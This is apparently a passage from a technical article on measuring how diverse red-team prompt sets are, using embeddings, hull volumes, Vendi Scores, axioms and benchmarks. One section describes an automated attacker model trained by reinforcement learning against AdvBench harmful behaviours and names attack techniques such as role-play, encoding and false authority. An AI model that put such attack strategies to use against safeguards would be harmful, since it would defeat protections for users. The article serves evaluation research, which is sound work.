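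One solution is to weight every category equally, regardless of how many prompts it contains. If each corner is a category, Rao's entropy then stays at 1.00 no matter how many copies the red team adds. Equal weighting prevents padding from distorting the balance between categories, but it doesn't show which categories contain only copies. A tester should therefore also report Q_c for each category.

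Another solution is to measure repetition separately. Carmona and colleagues define functional redundancy by counting how many species occupy each place in trait space, averaging that number over the community, and subtracting 1. If we treat each prompt as a species and give it a very small kernel, the four original prompts have a redundancy of 0. The padding at one corner raises this to (13 × 13 + 3 × 1)/16 − 1 = 9.75. The volume the kernels occupy doesn't change, so the tester can see that the set has become more repetitive but still covers as much of the space.

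### Measuring an attacker's diversity within each behaviour

Reinforcement learning can also make an automated attacker repeat itself, because it rewards attacks that already work. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking language model in three runs, while training the target model to resist. The attacker's reward depended only on success. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours from the AdvBench benchmark.

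Tava calculated the mean cosine distance between the valid attacks for each behaviour, summed these means, and divided the sum by the untrained attacker's. A ratio of 1 means the attacker has kept its original diversity within behaviours. The untrained attacker produced too few valid attacks for one behaviour, which left 25 behaviours for the comparison.

In Run 1, the ratio first rose to 1.41 and stayed above 1 for eight updates. It was 0.98 after the ninth update and 0.64 after the twenty-fourth and last. Between updates 16 and 18 it rose again from 0.66 to 0.83, so a single measurement could have been misleading.

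| Result after the last update | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the untrained attacker | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Mean distance within behaviours, before and after training | 0.221, 0.143 | 0.228, 0.137 | 0.235, 0.143 |
| Behaviours whose first attack succeeded, before and after training | 4%, 73% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 81% |
| Ratio after matching attacks by length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
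| Share of successes in the largest strategy family | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The tester chose the behaviours, so the differences between them are weak evidence about the attacker. Including them would have made the decline look smaller. With eight attacks per behaviour, the mean distance in Run 1 corresponds to a within-behaviour Rao's entropy of about 0.19 before training and 0.13 after it. If the between-behaviour part had been 0.30 both times (an invented figure), the pooled score would have fallen by 14%, although the diversity within behaviours fell by about 35%.

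Part of the measured decline may come from the attacks getting longer. Longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training, and the average length in Run 1 grew from 217 to 410 characters. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the ratios rose to around 0.7 but stayed below 1. This correction is incomplete because most of the trained attacks in Runs 1 and 3 fell into the longest group, which had no upper limit on length.

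The exact size of the decline is also somewhat uncertain. Tava stopped training after seeing that the ratios had fallen below the study's threshold of 0.75, and acknowledges that this could make the confidence intervals too optimistic. The study also had no comparison run with a fixed defender, so it can't show whether training the two models together caused the decline.

The ratio doesn't show how many kinds of attack the trained model still used. Runs 1 and 3 ended with almost the same ratio, but one of seven strategy families accounted for 79% of the successful attacks in Run 1, while the largest family in Run 3 accounted for 32%. A program assigned the attacks to families using the same embedding model that was used to calculate the distances, and no person checked the labels. A tester would need to know the mix of strategies as well as the distance within behaviours to tell the two attackers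 apart.

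## How much do the scores depend on the embedding, the dimension and the number of prompts?

Tava's distances and strategy families came from the same embedding model, so neither result reflects differences between attacks that the model doesn't capture. Every embedding model, or encoder, loses some differences because it reduces a whole text to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.

Suppose a red team has two sets of four prompts. The prompts in the malware set all ask for malware, using role-play, encoding, false authority and emotional appeal respectively. The prompts in the role-play set all use role-play, but ask for malware, a phishing email, a forged document and a stolen password. One toy encoder distinguishes prompts only by topic, and another only by technique. Under each encoder, the cosine distance between two prompts is 0.1 if they match on its feature and 0.9 if they don't.

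| Encoder | Mean pairwise distance, malware set | Mean pairwise distance, role-play set |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Technique | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The encoder determines whether a set that varies in topic counts as more diverse than one that varies in wording. Real attack generators produce both kinds. *RedTopic* (2025) reports that methods that start from assigned topics often reuse fixed templates, so their sentences are alike, while methods without assigned topics cover few topics. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that rewarding an attacker for distance between embeddings doesn't necessarily produce different attack styles or categories of risk.

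*emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software tool for computing diversity measures, compares about 800 essays by people with a similar number by language models on the same topics. With an encoder for meaning, the mean pairwise distance was nearly the same for the human essays (0.825) and the model essays (0.824). With an encoder for style, it was about four times as large for the human essays (0.348 compared with 0.089). Whether a study found a difference would therefore depend on which encoder it used. Scores from different encoders aren't on the same scale, so these figures don't show that the human essays vary more in meaning than in style.

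Encoders also have a maximum input length, and many programs cut off any text beyond it. Jailbreaks may put a long story before the harmful request, so two prompts with the same story and different requests could get identical embeddings. The *emb-diversity* tool can avoid this by splitting a long text into chunks, embedding each chunk and pooling the results.

### How much do results change between encoders?

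Su and colleagues built their benchmark from sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each sequence, one of variety, balance or disparity rose while the other two stayed fixed. A measure did well if it put the five datasets in the right order. They then embedded the same sentences with four encoders.

| Encoder | Dimensions | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (meaning) | 384 | Baseline; mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance |
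| Qwen3 (meaning) | 4,096 | Most measures did better; mean pairwise distance was reasonable on both |
| E5 (meaning) | 4,096 | Mean pairwise distance was strong on balance and weak on variety |
| Style Embedding (style) | 768 | The measures failed to capture semantic diversity |

The style encoder's failure is expected, since the datasets differed in topic. But a user could not have detected it from the scores alone. The formulas still return a precise number for each dataset, though it has little to do with the diversity the user wants to measure.

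The broad pattern was the same with all three semantic encoders, and disparity was the hardest property to detect with each. Results for individual measures differed between encoders. Graph Entropy, which scores how evenly each text's distances to the other texts are spread, had a correlation of 0.80 with the true order of disparity with MiniLM but only 0.50 with Qwen3. The minimum spanning tree had a lower correlation than Graph Entropy with MiniLM (0.68) but a higher average over the three encoders (0.70 compared with 0.61), so Su and colleagues recommend it for disparity. If they had used only MiniLM, they would have had reason to choose Graph Entropy instead.

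The results may be better with Qwen3 partly because the researchers had used the same encoder to pick topics that were far apart. They also caution that Qwen3 and E5 were trained for search and ranking, not to produce distances that reflect similarity of meaning.

Other studies found less sensitivity. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a paper on getting more varied creative writing from a language model, recomputed its scores with three encoders. The results were largely unchanged, although one encoder deviated slightly, mainly on diversity. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) used four image encoders, and the real images were at least as diverse as the generated ones under all four. *PLDiv* (2026), which proposes a new diversity measure, reports its comparison with human judgements separately for five text encoders.

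So a clear difference can remain when the encoder changes, at least among encoders that target the same property. None of these comparisons used attack prompts, though. To check an encoder, a tester can take attacks labelled by technique and topic, and compare pairs that share only a technique with pairs that share only a topic. If the pairs that share a topic are always closer together, the encoder is a poor choice for measuring diversity of technique.

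### Why volumes break down in high dimensions

Choosing an encoder also sets the number of dimensions, which affects volumes far more than distances. If every axis stretches by 5%, straight-line distances grow by 5%, but a volume in d dimensions grows by a factor of 1.05^d.

| Dimensions | Increase in distance | Factor by which volume grows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 5% | 1.63 |
| 100 | 5% | 132 |
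| 384 | 5% | about 140 million |

In 384 dimensions, a test set that is 5% wider than another in every dimension has 140 million times the volume. Readers who see only the volume ratio will probably not guess that the difference in width is so small. Taking the d-th root of the volume, where d is the number of dimensions, brings the factor back to 1.05. The geometric mean of the standard deviations does this. *Diversity, Density, and Homogeneity* (2020) notes that the plain product of the standard deviations easily goes to infinity or zero. Its density measure uses a root of order √d instead, assuming that about √d dimensions capture most of the variance. With that root, the same 5% stretch still multiplies the result by 2.6.

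Ball coverage has the same problem if the tester measures it as a share of volume. *Dimensionality's Blessing* (2018), a paper on clustering images, points out that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's volume lies near its surface. Reducing the radius of a 384-dimensional sphere by 5% leaves about three billionths of its volume.

Hull volumes can also be too small for a computer to store. If 385 prompts, the fewest that can have a nonzero volume in 384 dimensions, were all exactly 1 apart, their hull would have a volume of about 10^−884, which standard arithmetic rounds to zero. In a related fault, Owie's program could treat two different but very small hull scores as a tie.

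Ecologists can have too few points even in far fewer dimensions. *Functional richness shows spatial scale dependency in Pheidole ant assemblages* describes each ant species by five traits, so a hull needs at least six species, but 800 of the study's 870 plots had five or fewer. The researchers switched to a measure based on a tree of similarities.

A point is inside the hull only if it is a weighted average of other points. With many dimensions this is rare, so nearly all points are corners of the hull. In *Unlocking the Depths*, a study of deep-sea fish, 26 of 41 species were corners in only four dimensions. If prompts are scattered at random and symmetrically around a centre in d dimensions, it takes 2d of them for an even chance that the hull contains the centre. In one dimension, this is the chance that two points fall on opposite sides of the centre. In 384 dimensions, it takes 768 prompts.

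Many programs scale each embedding to length 1, which puts all the prompts on the surface of a sphere. No point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it, so every distinct prompt is a corner of the hull, and in general each new paraphrase adds some volume. The distinction between extreme and interior prompts, which explains much of the hull's behaviour in two dimensions, no longer applies.

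Computing time is the other obstacle. According to *Convex Hulls of Random Walks in Higher Dimensions* (2017), the worst-case time for an exact hull of n points grows at least as fast as n^(d/2), with d/2 rounded down. In 10 dimensions, doubling the number of prompts can multiply the time by 32. In 384 dimensions, the factor is 2^192, or about 6 × 10^57.

### What projection keeps and loses

Most analysts therefore project the embeddings into a few dimensions before they compute a hull. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes to follow the directions of greatest variance, and the analyst keeps only the top few. This projection can shorten the distances between points but never lengthen them, and the analyst can report what share of the variance it retains.

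PCA can easily lose a rare attack. Suppose one coordinate reflects an unusual technique, and its value is 0 for 99 of 100 prompts and 3 for the other. Its variance is only about 0.09. If two unrelated coordinates each have a variance of 1, a two-dimensional PCA map keeps them and drops the one that reflects the technique. The map then no longer separates the unusual attack from the other prompts, however far apart they were originally.

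UMAP instead links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points in a few dimensions so that linked points stay close together. It measures closeness relative to the local spacing, so multiplying all the distances in a set by ten doesn't change the links. A set of light paraphrases can therefore fill as large a map as a set of very different attacks. UMAP also uses random numbers, and Su and colleagues note that different runs can give different results.

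The areas of two separately fitted maps are not comparable, even with PCA. Suppose one test set varies in two directions and another in ten, with the same variance in each direction. Their two-dimensional maps have similar areas, but the first retains all of the variance and the second only 20%.

A better method is to fit one map to all the sets together. *The Human‐Imprinted Regional Species Pool* (Grothe, Dädlow and colleagues, 2026) placed commercially sold and wild plants from Switzerland in one shared trait space before comparing them. But if one set has 10,000 prompts and another has 100, the larger set will mostly determine the axes, and adding a third set can change the comparison between the first two. Fitting the map to equal numbers of prompts from each set reduces the imbalance, and fitting it to a fixed reference pool also stops the axes from changing when somebody adds a set.

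Results also depend on the settings used for UMAP. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 websites that students had built with AI tools. They grouped the designs using 60 combinations of settings for UMAP and a clustering method, and found between 3 and 12 groups, with a median of 7. They therefore use their map only as a description, and also compute a Vendi Score of order 2 directly from the similarities. That score was 12.0, while two effective numbers based on their preferred grouping were 6.0 and 8.0.

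A projected hull can be good enough for choosing samples but not for measuring coverage. *Diversity Promoting Online Sampling for Streaming Video Summarization* (2016) says that the projected hull may not reflect the true volume, but that it works well in practice for picking varied video frames. Picking frames only requires a rough idea of which candidate adds more. Measuring how much of an attack space a test set covers requires the size itself, which a projected area doesn't provide.

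Measures with the same name can also use different projections of the data. "Convex hull volume" is the hull's area in a two-dimensional UMAP projection in Su and colleagues' benchmark, but its volume in a three-dimensional one in the *emb-diversity* tool. The measure ranked last in that benchmark, and the projection may be part of the reason.

### Distance concentration

Distances remain more informative than volumes as the dimension d grows, but they also become less informative. A squared distance is the sum of d squared differences. If the coordinates are independent and equally spread, the average of this sum grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d. Distances therefore differ less relative to their size, an effect known as distance concentration. The figures below show this effect for random points with bell-shaped coordinates.

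| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the distances, as a share of their mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 52% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 384 | 3.6% |
| 4,096 | 1.1% |

*Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) says that concentration undermines many estimates based on similarity functions. It also describes hubs, which are points among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. A prompt that is a hub could appear to cover much of a pool of attacks without closely resembling those attacks.

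Concentration makes ball coverage very sensitive to the radius. Suppose 100 prompts and a large pool of attacks all point in random directions in 384 dimensions. Nearly all cosine distances then lie between 0.85 and 1.15. The prompts cover about 0.4% of the pool with a radius of 0.80, 15% with 0.85 and 92% with 0.90. A tester could get almost any coverage figure by adjusting the radius slightly.

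Mean pairwise distance levels off near 1, because unrelated texts have a cosine distance close to 1. Su and colleagues tested their tool on 1,000 lines of text, starting with news and then mixing in research abstracts, software archives and video transcripts. The mean distance rose by 17%, from 0.812 to 0.952, while the Vendi Score rose from 90 to 203.

However, small differences between distances can still be meaningful, because random variation shrinks along with them. *Dimensionality's Blessing* uses this to cluster images, because images from different sources concentrate on separate thin shells and rarely mix. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) also mentions techniques that could exploit the simpler geometry. Real embeddings also concentrate less than random points, since their coordinates are not independent. The human essays had a Vendi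 Score of only 89, although their embeddings had 768 dimensions.

The benchmark by Su and colleagues also tested the effect of dimension, using simulated points in 256 to 4,096 dimensions. Four measures, including the Vendi Score and Graph Entropy, ordered the datasets well at every dimension tested. Mean pairwise distance fell below the researchers' standard at 256 and 1,024 dimensions, and the log-determinant fell below it at 2,048. Performance did not decline steadily as the dimension rose, which is reassuring, but the test was easy. In 384 dimensions, points from different categories were typically at least 39 times as far apart as points from the same category, so the concentration of distances in high dimensions could hardly hide the groups.

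### Larger sets can get higher scores

Two red teams may draw prompts from the same source and still get different scores because one drew more prompts. The table shows expected values for prompts distributed along a line in a bell shape with a standard deviation of 1.

| Prompts | Hull length | Sum of pairwise distances | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 51 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5,590 | 1.13 |
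| 1,000 | 6.5 | 564,000 | 1.13 |

The hull grows because a larger sample contains more extreme prompts, and the sum grows because there are more pairs. Su and colleagues warn that the total length of the spanning tree and Graph Entropy are also sums, so their values are not comparable between sets of different sizes.

Mean nearest-neighbour distance is an average that also depends on the number of prompts. It falls as prompts from the same source are added, because each prompt's nearest neighbour is then closer. The Vendi Score usually rises as prompts are added. For n prompts in random directions in d dimensions, the score of order 2 is about nd/(n + d − 1). In 384 dimensions, this gives 80 for 100 prompts, 278 for 1,000 and 370 for 10,000. In 4,096 dimensions, even 10,000 prompts give only about 2,900, well short of the limit of 4,096. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*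 confirms on four datasets that, with cosine similarity, the number of samples the score needs depends on the embedding's dimension.

Ecologists correct for size by rarefaction, which means comparing random subsamples of equal size. For test sets, it takes five steps.

1. Embed all the sets with the same encoder. If the measure needs a projection, fit one shared map.
2. Choose a sample size m that is smaller than the smallest set.
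3. Draw m prompts at random from each set, without replacement, and compute the score.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
5. Report the average score for each set and the interval that contains the middle 95% of its scores.

The Swiss plant data show how group size can affect a comparison. Species available only from commerce made up 68% of the tree species, so without a correction their hull would tend to be larger. Grothe and colleagues still found that these species had the lowest functional richness among trees, so their number can't explain that result. They also had the lowest functional richness among herbs, but they made up only 18% of the herb species, which alone would tend to make an uncorrected hull smaller.

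Owie describes another correction from Reising, which divides a set's score by the highest score possible for any set of the same size from the same pool. This puts sets of different sizes on a common scale, but finding the highest score exactly would mean trying every possible subset of that size.

Rarefaction compares test sets at an equal number of prompts. If one team's 1,000 prompts, rarefied to 100, score the same as another team's 100, the two teams vary their attacks equally at that sample size. The larger set may still cover more attacks, because a technique that occurs once in 1,000 prompts appears in only 10% of subsamples of 100. A tester who cares about rare attacks should therefore also report the full set's score.

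The intervals are also misleadingly narrow when the subsample size m is close to the size of the set, because the subsamples are then nearly identical. Bootstrapping avoids this by drawing with replacement, but that puts exact copies into the sample, which lower the nearest-neighbour distance. Tava avoided both problems by computing each behaviour's mean distance first and then resampling whole behaviours 2,000 times. This also accounts for the dependence between the eight attacks on each behaviour. The intervals can affect the verdict. At an interim check in Run 1, the attacker had kept 67% of its original diversity, below the 75% threshold, but the run did not yet count as a loss of diversity because the interval reached 75.4%.

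### Checking a reported score

If a red team reports that its new test set is more diverse than an old one, an auditor with access to both sets can repeat the comparison with other reasonable embeddings, dimensions and numbers of prompts. The auditor should choose these before seeing any results.

- **Encoders:** Use at least two semantic encoders and one that responds to style or technique. If the semantic encoders disagree, the claim is unsettled. If they agree with each other but not with the style encoder, the new set may be more diverse in topic and less diverse in form, and the red team should report both findings.
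- **Dimensions:** Compute distance-based scores in the full space. For a hull, use shared maps with, say, two, five and ten dimensions. A ranking that holds only in two dimensions may come from the projection.
- **Sample sizes:** Compare equal numbers of prompts, at two or more sizes, with intervals. Prompts should also be of similar length, because length affects embeddings. For the test with news and other text, Su and colleagues used only lines of 201 to 300 characters.

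With three encoders, three numbers of dimensions and two sample sizes, a hull comparison has 18 versions. The auditor should report how many of them favour the new set and which choices reverse the result. If the new set is ahead in all 18, the ranking doesn't depend on the choices tested. If it is ahead in ten, the red team's original figure mostly reflects which version the team happened to compute.

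## What do axioms and controlled tests show about the measures?

A ranking can stay the same across all encoders, dimensions and sample sizes and still be wrong if the measure is poor. To check a measure, researchers either state axioms that any good measure should satisfy and look for sets on which it violates them, or build datasets whose order of diversity they already know and test whether the measure reproduces that order.

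### Three axioms

Mironov and Prokhorenkova define a diversity measure as any function that turns a table of the distances between n items into one number and doesn't depend on the order of the items. They propose three axioms, in which D(A) is the score of a set with distances aᵢⱼ.

- Monotonicity: if at least one distance grows and none shrinks, the score must rise. In symbols, if aᵢⱼ ≥ bᵢⱼ for all pairs and aᵢⱼ > bᵢⱼ for at least one, then D(A) > D(B).
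- Uniqueness: a new item must be worth more than a copy. If x differs from all of x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, and x′ is a copy of one of them, then the set x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, x must score higher than the set x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, x′.
- Continuity: the score must not jump. As the distances in one set approach those in another, the scores must approach each other too.

Requiring continuity rules out some bad measures that satisfy monotonicity and uniqueness. For example, suppose a measure ranks sets by their number of distinct items and uses mean pairwise distance only to break ties. A program could get a nearly perfect score by putting 16 prompts into four tight clumps at the corners of a square, with tiny gaps between the prompts in each clump.

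Mironov and Prokhorenkova checked 14 existing measures, and none satisfies all three axioms. These are their results for some of the measures described earlier.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leinster–Cobbold index | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rényi kernel entropy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vendi Score | No | No | Yes |
| Determinant of the similarity matrix | No | No | Yes |
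| Energy | No | No | Yes |
| Sum of nearest-neighbour distances | No | No | Yes |
| Share of distinct items | No | Yes | No |

Mean pairwise distance fails uniqueness because it can be higher with duplicates at the edges than with distinct points in the middle. When 16 points are piled up at the corners of a square, moving a duplicate anywhere else in the square lowers the mean. Energy also fails, because any duplicate makes it minus infinity, whatever the other distances are. Mironov and Prokhorenkova advise against using energy to compare arbitrary datasets, but consider it safe for a program to maximise when building a diverse set, because this pushes close items apart.

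Convex hull volume isn't among the 14. It satisfies continuity but not uniqueness, since replacing an interior prompt with a copy of another prompt doesn't change the hull. It also fails monotonicity, as an example below shows.

### How the determinant and the Vendi Score fail

The determinant can rise when two prompts become more alike. In Mironov and Prokhorenkova's counterexample, one prompt has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 to two others. When the similarity between those two rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the determinant also rises, from 0.278 to 0.312. For three prompts with similarities a, b and c, the determinant is

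1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c².

With b and c fixed, this is largest when a equals bc, which is 0.42 here. When a is below that value, making the two prompts more alike increases the volume the three arrows span.

The counterexample for the Vendi Score uses three arrows of length 1 at angles of 0, 0.6 and 2.0 radians, with cosine similarity. Moving the arrow at 2.0 to 2.1 takes it further from both others, but the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. The score is calculated from eigenvalues that reflect how the arrows spread over perpendicular axes, and two arrows pointing in opposite directions lie on the same axis. The arrows at 0 and 2.0 are already more than a right angle apart, so moving them further apart brings them closer to a single axis.

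Rényi kernel entropy also falls in this example, from 0.636 to 0.612, although the table lists it as monotonic. It is computed from the average of the squared similarities, so making a negative similarity more negative raises that average and lowers the entropy. The "yes" in the table therefore holds only when no similarity is negative.

The Vendi Score can fall as points move apart even when all similarities are positive. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) used a similarity of e^(−d²/2), which is always positive. It placed one point at a distance of 1 from two others and increased the distance between those two from 1.76 to 1.99. The Vendi Score fell from 2.294 to 2.288 and the determinant from 0.375 to 0.347. The hull's area drops much more on the same points, from 0.42 to 0.10, because pulling the two points apart flattens the triangle.

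To see how often such failures occur in real embeddings, Ban and colleagues divided 50,000 image embeddings into batches of ten. They increased one distance at a time while keeping the others in the batch fixed, which gave 225,000 comparisons. With the largest possible increases (a median of 39%), the determinant fell in 88% of cases and the Vendi Score in 34%. With small increases (a median of 4.6%), the determinant fell in 21% of cases and the Vendi Score in 0.09%. When the Vendi Score fell after a large increase, the median drop was only 0.045%, so this failure would rarely change which of two sets scored higher unless they were almost tied.

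Violations of uniqueness had larger effects. When Ban and colleagues replaced one image in a batch with an exact copy of another, mean pairwise distance rose in 19% of 450,000 cases, Rényi kernel entropy in 13% and the Vendi Score in 2%. The median wrong increase was between 1.5% and 2.7%. A red team that selects prompts by mean distance could therefore easily score a duplicate above an ordinary new attack.

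### Measures that satisfy all three axioms

Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures to prove that the axioms are compatible. One of them, MultiDimVolume, multiplies the distances between all pairs of items in a group. It finds the largest product for each group size from 2 to n and adds these up.

For prompts at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the largest distance is 3 and the product of all three distances is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, so the score is 3 + 6 = 9. If the prompt at 1 becomes a copy of the one at 0, the product is zero and the score drops to 3.

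The other measure, IntegralMaxClique, finds the largest group of items that are all at least a threshold distance t apart, adds up the distances within that group, and integrates this sum over all values of t.

Both measures are NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm can handle every large case in a reasonable time. Mironov and Prokhorenkova suggest that such measures might still be usable for around 100 items, though the method would have to avoid checking all 10^30 possible groups. Very small products are another problem. If 100 prompts were all 0.8 apart, the product over the whole set would have 4,950 factors and come to about 10^−480. A variant that takes a root of each product avoids this and still satisfies the axioms.

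The axioms also affect how a measure treats balance. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that, under uniqueness and continuity, the score can't depend on which items the duplicates copy. Suppose adding a copy of prompt A gave a higher score than adding a copy of prompt B. If we moved the copy of B very slightly, it would no longer be a copy. By continuity, the set containing it would still score lower than the set with the copy of A, but by uniqueness it would have to score higher, which is a contradiction.

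So if a set has one prompt at each corner of a square plus 12 duplicates of those prompts, it must get the same score whether the duplicates are all at one corner or three at each. This makes sense for coverage, because the set reaches the same four places either way. But a measure that satisfies the axioms can't reflect the balance between categories when the prompts within each category are identical. A tester who wants to know whether one attack dominates the average success rate needs a different measure.

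Monotonicity is a less suitable axiom for coverage because it requires the score to rise whenever a prompt moves away from all the others, even if the prompt leaves the reference space or turns into gibberish.

### Adding a test should not lower coverage

Because Mironov and Prokhorenkova keep the number of items fixed, their axioms don't say whether a score may fall when a red team adds a test. For coverage, the rule should be that

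if T contains every prompt in S, then coverage(S) ≤ coverage(T).

If the reference space is fixed, adding a prompt to a test set can't reduce its coverage. Mironov and Prokhorenkova mention a stricter rule, from earlier work by Xie and colleagues, that the union of two sets must be more diverse than either set alone. This rule is too strict for coverage, because adding a duplicate prompt covers nothing new.

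The example below starts with three prompts at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, then adds a fourth to fill the gap in the centre.

| Measure | Three prompts | With a fourth in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Total length of the minimum spanning tree | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| Vendi Score (similarity e^(−d²/2)) | 2.13 | 1.94 |
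| Determinant (same similarity) | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Convex hull area | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The fourth prompt is a new attack in an untested place, yet adding it leaves the hull area unchanged and lowers the other five scores. The spanning tree gets shorter because each corner can now connect to the centre, and three links of 0.58 are shorter in total than two links of 1. A red team that had to keep any of those five scores high would have a reason to leave the new attack out.

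### Geometric Kernel Diversity

Ban and colleagues propose a measure that satisfies all three axioms for points in ordinary Euclidean space and always rises when a new point joins the set. Geometric Kernel Diversity (GKD) places a kernel, or mound, with a volume of 1 on each prompt. Where mounds overlap, GKD uses the height of the tallest one, whereas a kernel-density hypervolume starts by adding the heights up. The score is the volume under the resulting surface,

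GKD = ∫ φ(distance from z to the nearest prompt) dz,

where φ is the height of a mound at a given distance from its centre, and the integral runs over all locations z.

An exact copy of a prompt adds nothing, because its mound coincides with an existing one. Prompts that are very far apart each add almost 1. GKD is therefore a kind of effective number, between 1 and the number of distinct prompts.

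For their main version, Ban and colleagues chose a mound shape, a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, that gives a simple formula for two prompts at a distance r:

GKD = 1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²).

The scale parameter σ sets how far apart two prompts must be to count as different. For embeddings of length 1, the straight-line distance is the square root of twice the cosine distance. A prompt and a light paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are therefore 0.14 apart, and two prompts with a similarity of 0.6 are 0.89 apart.

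| σ | GKD for similarity 0.99 | GKD for similarity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.99 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.41 |

With σ at 0.05, a rewording counts as most of a new attack. The axioms hold for every positive σ, so they don't help a tester choose one. A tester can reasonably set σ so that known paraphrases score close to 1, and use the same value for every set in a comparison.

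For prompts on a line, GKD is 1 plus the sum of Δ/√(Δ² + 4σ²) over the gaps Δ between neighbours. With σ = 0.25, a set with two prompts at 0 and two at 1 has a GKD of 1.89, while a set of four evenly spaced prompts from 0 to 1 has a GKD of 2.66. Mean pairwise distance is instead higher for the first set (0.67) than for the second (0.56).

A new prompt raises GKD by less than 1, however far away it is, because its mound has a volume of 1 and always overlaps the others slightly. So one extreme prompt can't dominate the score the way it can with a hull. The gain is smaller when the set already has prompts nearby. But gibberish prompts also raise GKD, so the prompts need a separate validity check.

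The difficult part of the proof is monotonicity, which requires showing that moving the mounds apart reduces their overlap. This is hard because sometimes every continuous movement from one arrangement to the other shrinks some distance on the way. The corresponding statement for equal balls is the Kneser–Poulsen conjecture, which mathematicians have proved in the plane but not in general for three or more dimensions. Ban and colleagues prove monotonicity without relying on the conjecture, in four steps.

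1. Write the mound as a weighted mixture of bell-shaped curves of many widths.
2. For each width, apply a theorem by Mourtada, which implies that the volume under the highest curves can't fall if no distance shrinks.
3. Combine the widths. This shows that GKD can't fall.
4. Rule out a tie. If GKD stayed the same, unions of balls around the two sets of points would have equal volumes at almost every radius. A theorem by Gorbovickis excludes this, because with large enough balls the more spread-out set has the larger union.

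Uniqueness is easier to prove, because replacing a distinct prompt with a copy removes a mound that was the tallest at some locations, which reduces the volume. The paper is new, and the researchers disclose that generative AI tools supplied critical ingredients for some proofs, which they checked themselves.

Ban and colleagues give exact algorithms for up to three dimensions. For text embeddings, a tester would have to use their randomised approximation, which repeats the following trial.

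1. Pick a prompt at random, then a random point inside its mound.
2. Pick prompts at random, with repeats allowed, until one has a mound that contains the point.
3. Record the number of picks made in step 2.

The expected number of picks equals GKD. A point that lies inside c of the n mounds is c times as likely to come up in step 1 as a point inside only one, but finding a mound that contains it takes n/c picks on average. The two effects cancel, so every part of the combined volume counts once.

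For 10,000 prompts, keeping the error to at most 5% with 95% confidence takes about 124 million picks. That is feasible, since computing all the pairwise distances already involves 50 million pairs. But a 5% error is too large to detect small differences, such as the 0.3% rise in GKD in Ban and colleagues' three-point test, where the Vendi Score wrongly fell.

GKD leaves the original question open, because no fast measure is known for arbitrary tables of distances. Ban and colleagues also don't claim that GKD works better than other measures in any particular application.

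### EmbDivBench

The axioms concern single changes to a set. Su and colleagues also tested all 21 of their measures on whole datasets of 10,000 items with EmbDivBench, the benchmark they used to compare encoders. The items belong to categories, which belong to broader super-categories. Only one component of diversity changes within each sequence of five datasets.

| Component | What changes over the five levels | What stays fixed |
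|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 categories | Equal category sizes, 10 super-categories |
| Balance | From one category with half the items and four more with 30% between them, to 50 equal categories | 50 categories, 10 super-categories |
| Disparity | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 super-categories | 50 equal categories |

Su and colleagues built every sequence five times, with different random seeds, for each of two kinds of data. The simulated data are random points around category centres, which lie around super-category centres. The natural data are Wikipedia sentences, with topics as categories and broader domains as super-categories. The measures use the points or embeddings but not the labels.

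The result for each sequence is a rank correlation between the scores and the true order. It is 1 if the measure puts all five datasets in the right order, 0.9 if it swaps two neighbours, and −1 if it reverses the order.

On the simulated data, six measures averaged at least 0.9 on every component with little variation between seeds: mean pairwise distance, the log-determinant, the Vendi Score, Rényi kernel entropy, Graph Entropy and DCScore, which estimates how easily each item can be told apart from the rest. No measure met that standard on Wikipedia text.

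| Measure | Average correlation on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | 0.85 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour (Chamfer) distance | 0.82 |
| Vendi Score | 0.77 |

Cluster Inertia sorts the items into 200 clusters and adds up their squared distances from the cluster centres. The correlation for mean pairwise distance fell by about half when the data changed from simulated points to text, and the log-determinant's correlation on disparity fell from 1.00 to 0.24. Convex hull volume ranked last on both kinds of data.

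Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance. They recommend Chamfer distance or the minimum spanning tree for variety, Graph Entropy for balance and the minimum spanning tree for disparity. No measure responded to only one of these three components, so a higher score doesn't show which of them has changed. For testers with no particular component in mind, Su and colleagues suggest Graph Entropy, with the Vendi Score as the second choice.

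### Why Graph Entropy came first, and where it fails

Graph Entropy measures how evenly each item's distances to the others are spread. For item i, divide each distance by the sum of all its distances, so that the results are shares:

fᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / (sum of dᵢₖ over all k).

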